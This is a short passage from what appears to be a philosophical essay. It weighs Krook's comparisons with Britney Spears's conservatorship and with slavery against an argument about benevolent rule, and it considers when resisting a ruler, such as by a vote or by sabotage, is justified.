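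Krook's own comparison with the singer Britney Spears supports this emphasis on reversibility. She lived under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021, with her father in charge of her affairs. The public was shocked less that someone else made her decisions than that she wanted the arrangement to end and could not end it, while others earned money from it. His other comparison, with slave-owners who claimed that their slaves were happy, is weaker support for his view. Slaves were not better off in their own judgment, and their owners lived on their labour, so we can't infer from our horror at slavery what to think of a ruler that took nothing from its subjects.

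How strong a reason people need to resist also depends on what resisting involves. A voter who prefers a slightly worse government that she can dismiss is asking her fellow citizens to accept a modest loss that she will share. Someone who sabotages the system that runs the hospitals may kill people who were content with it, and would need a much better reason than hurt pride.
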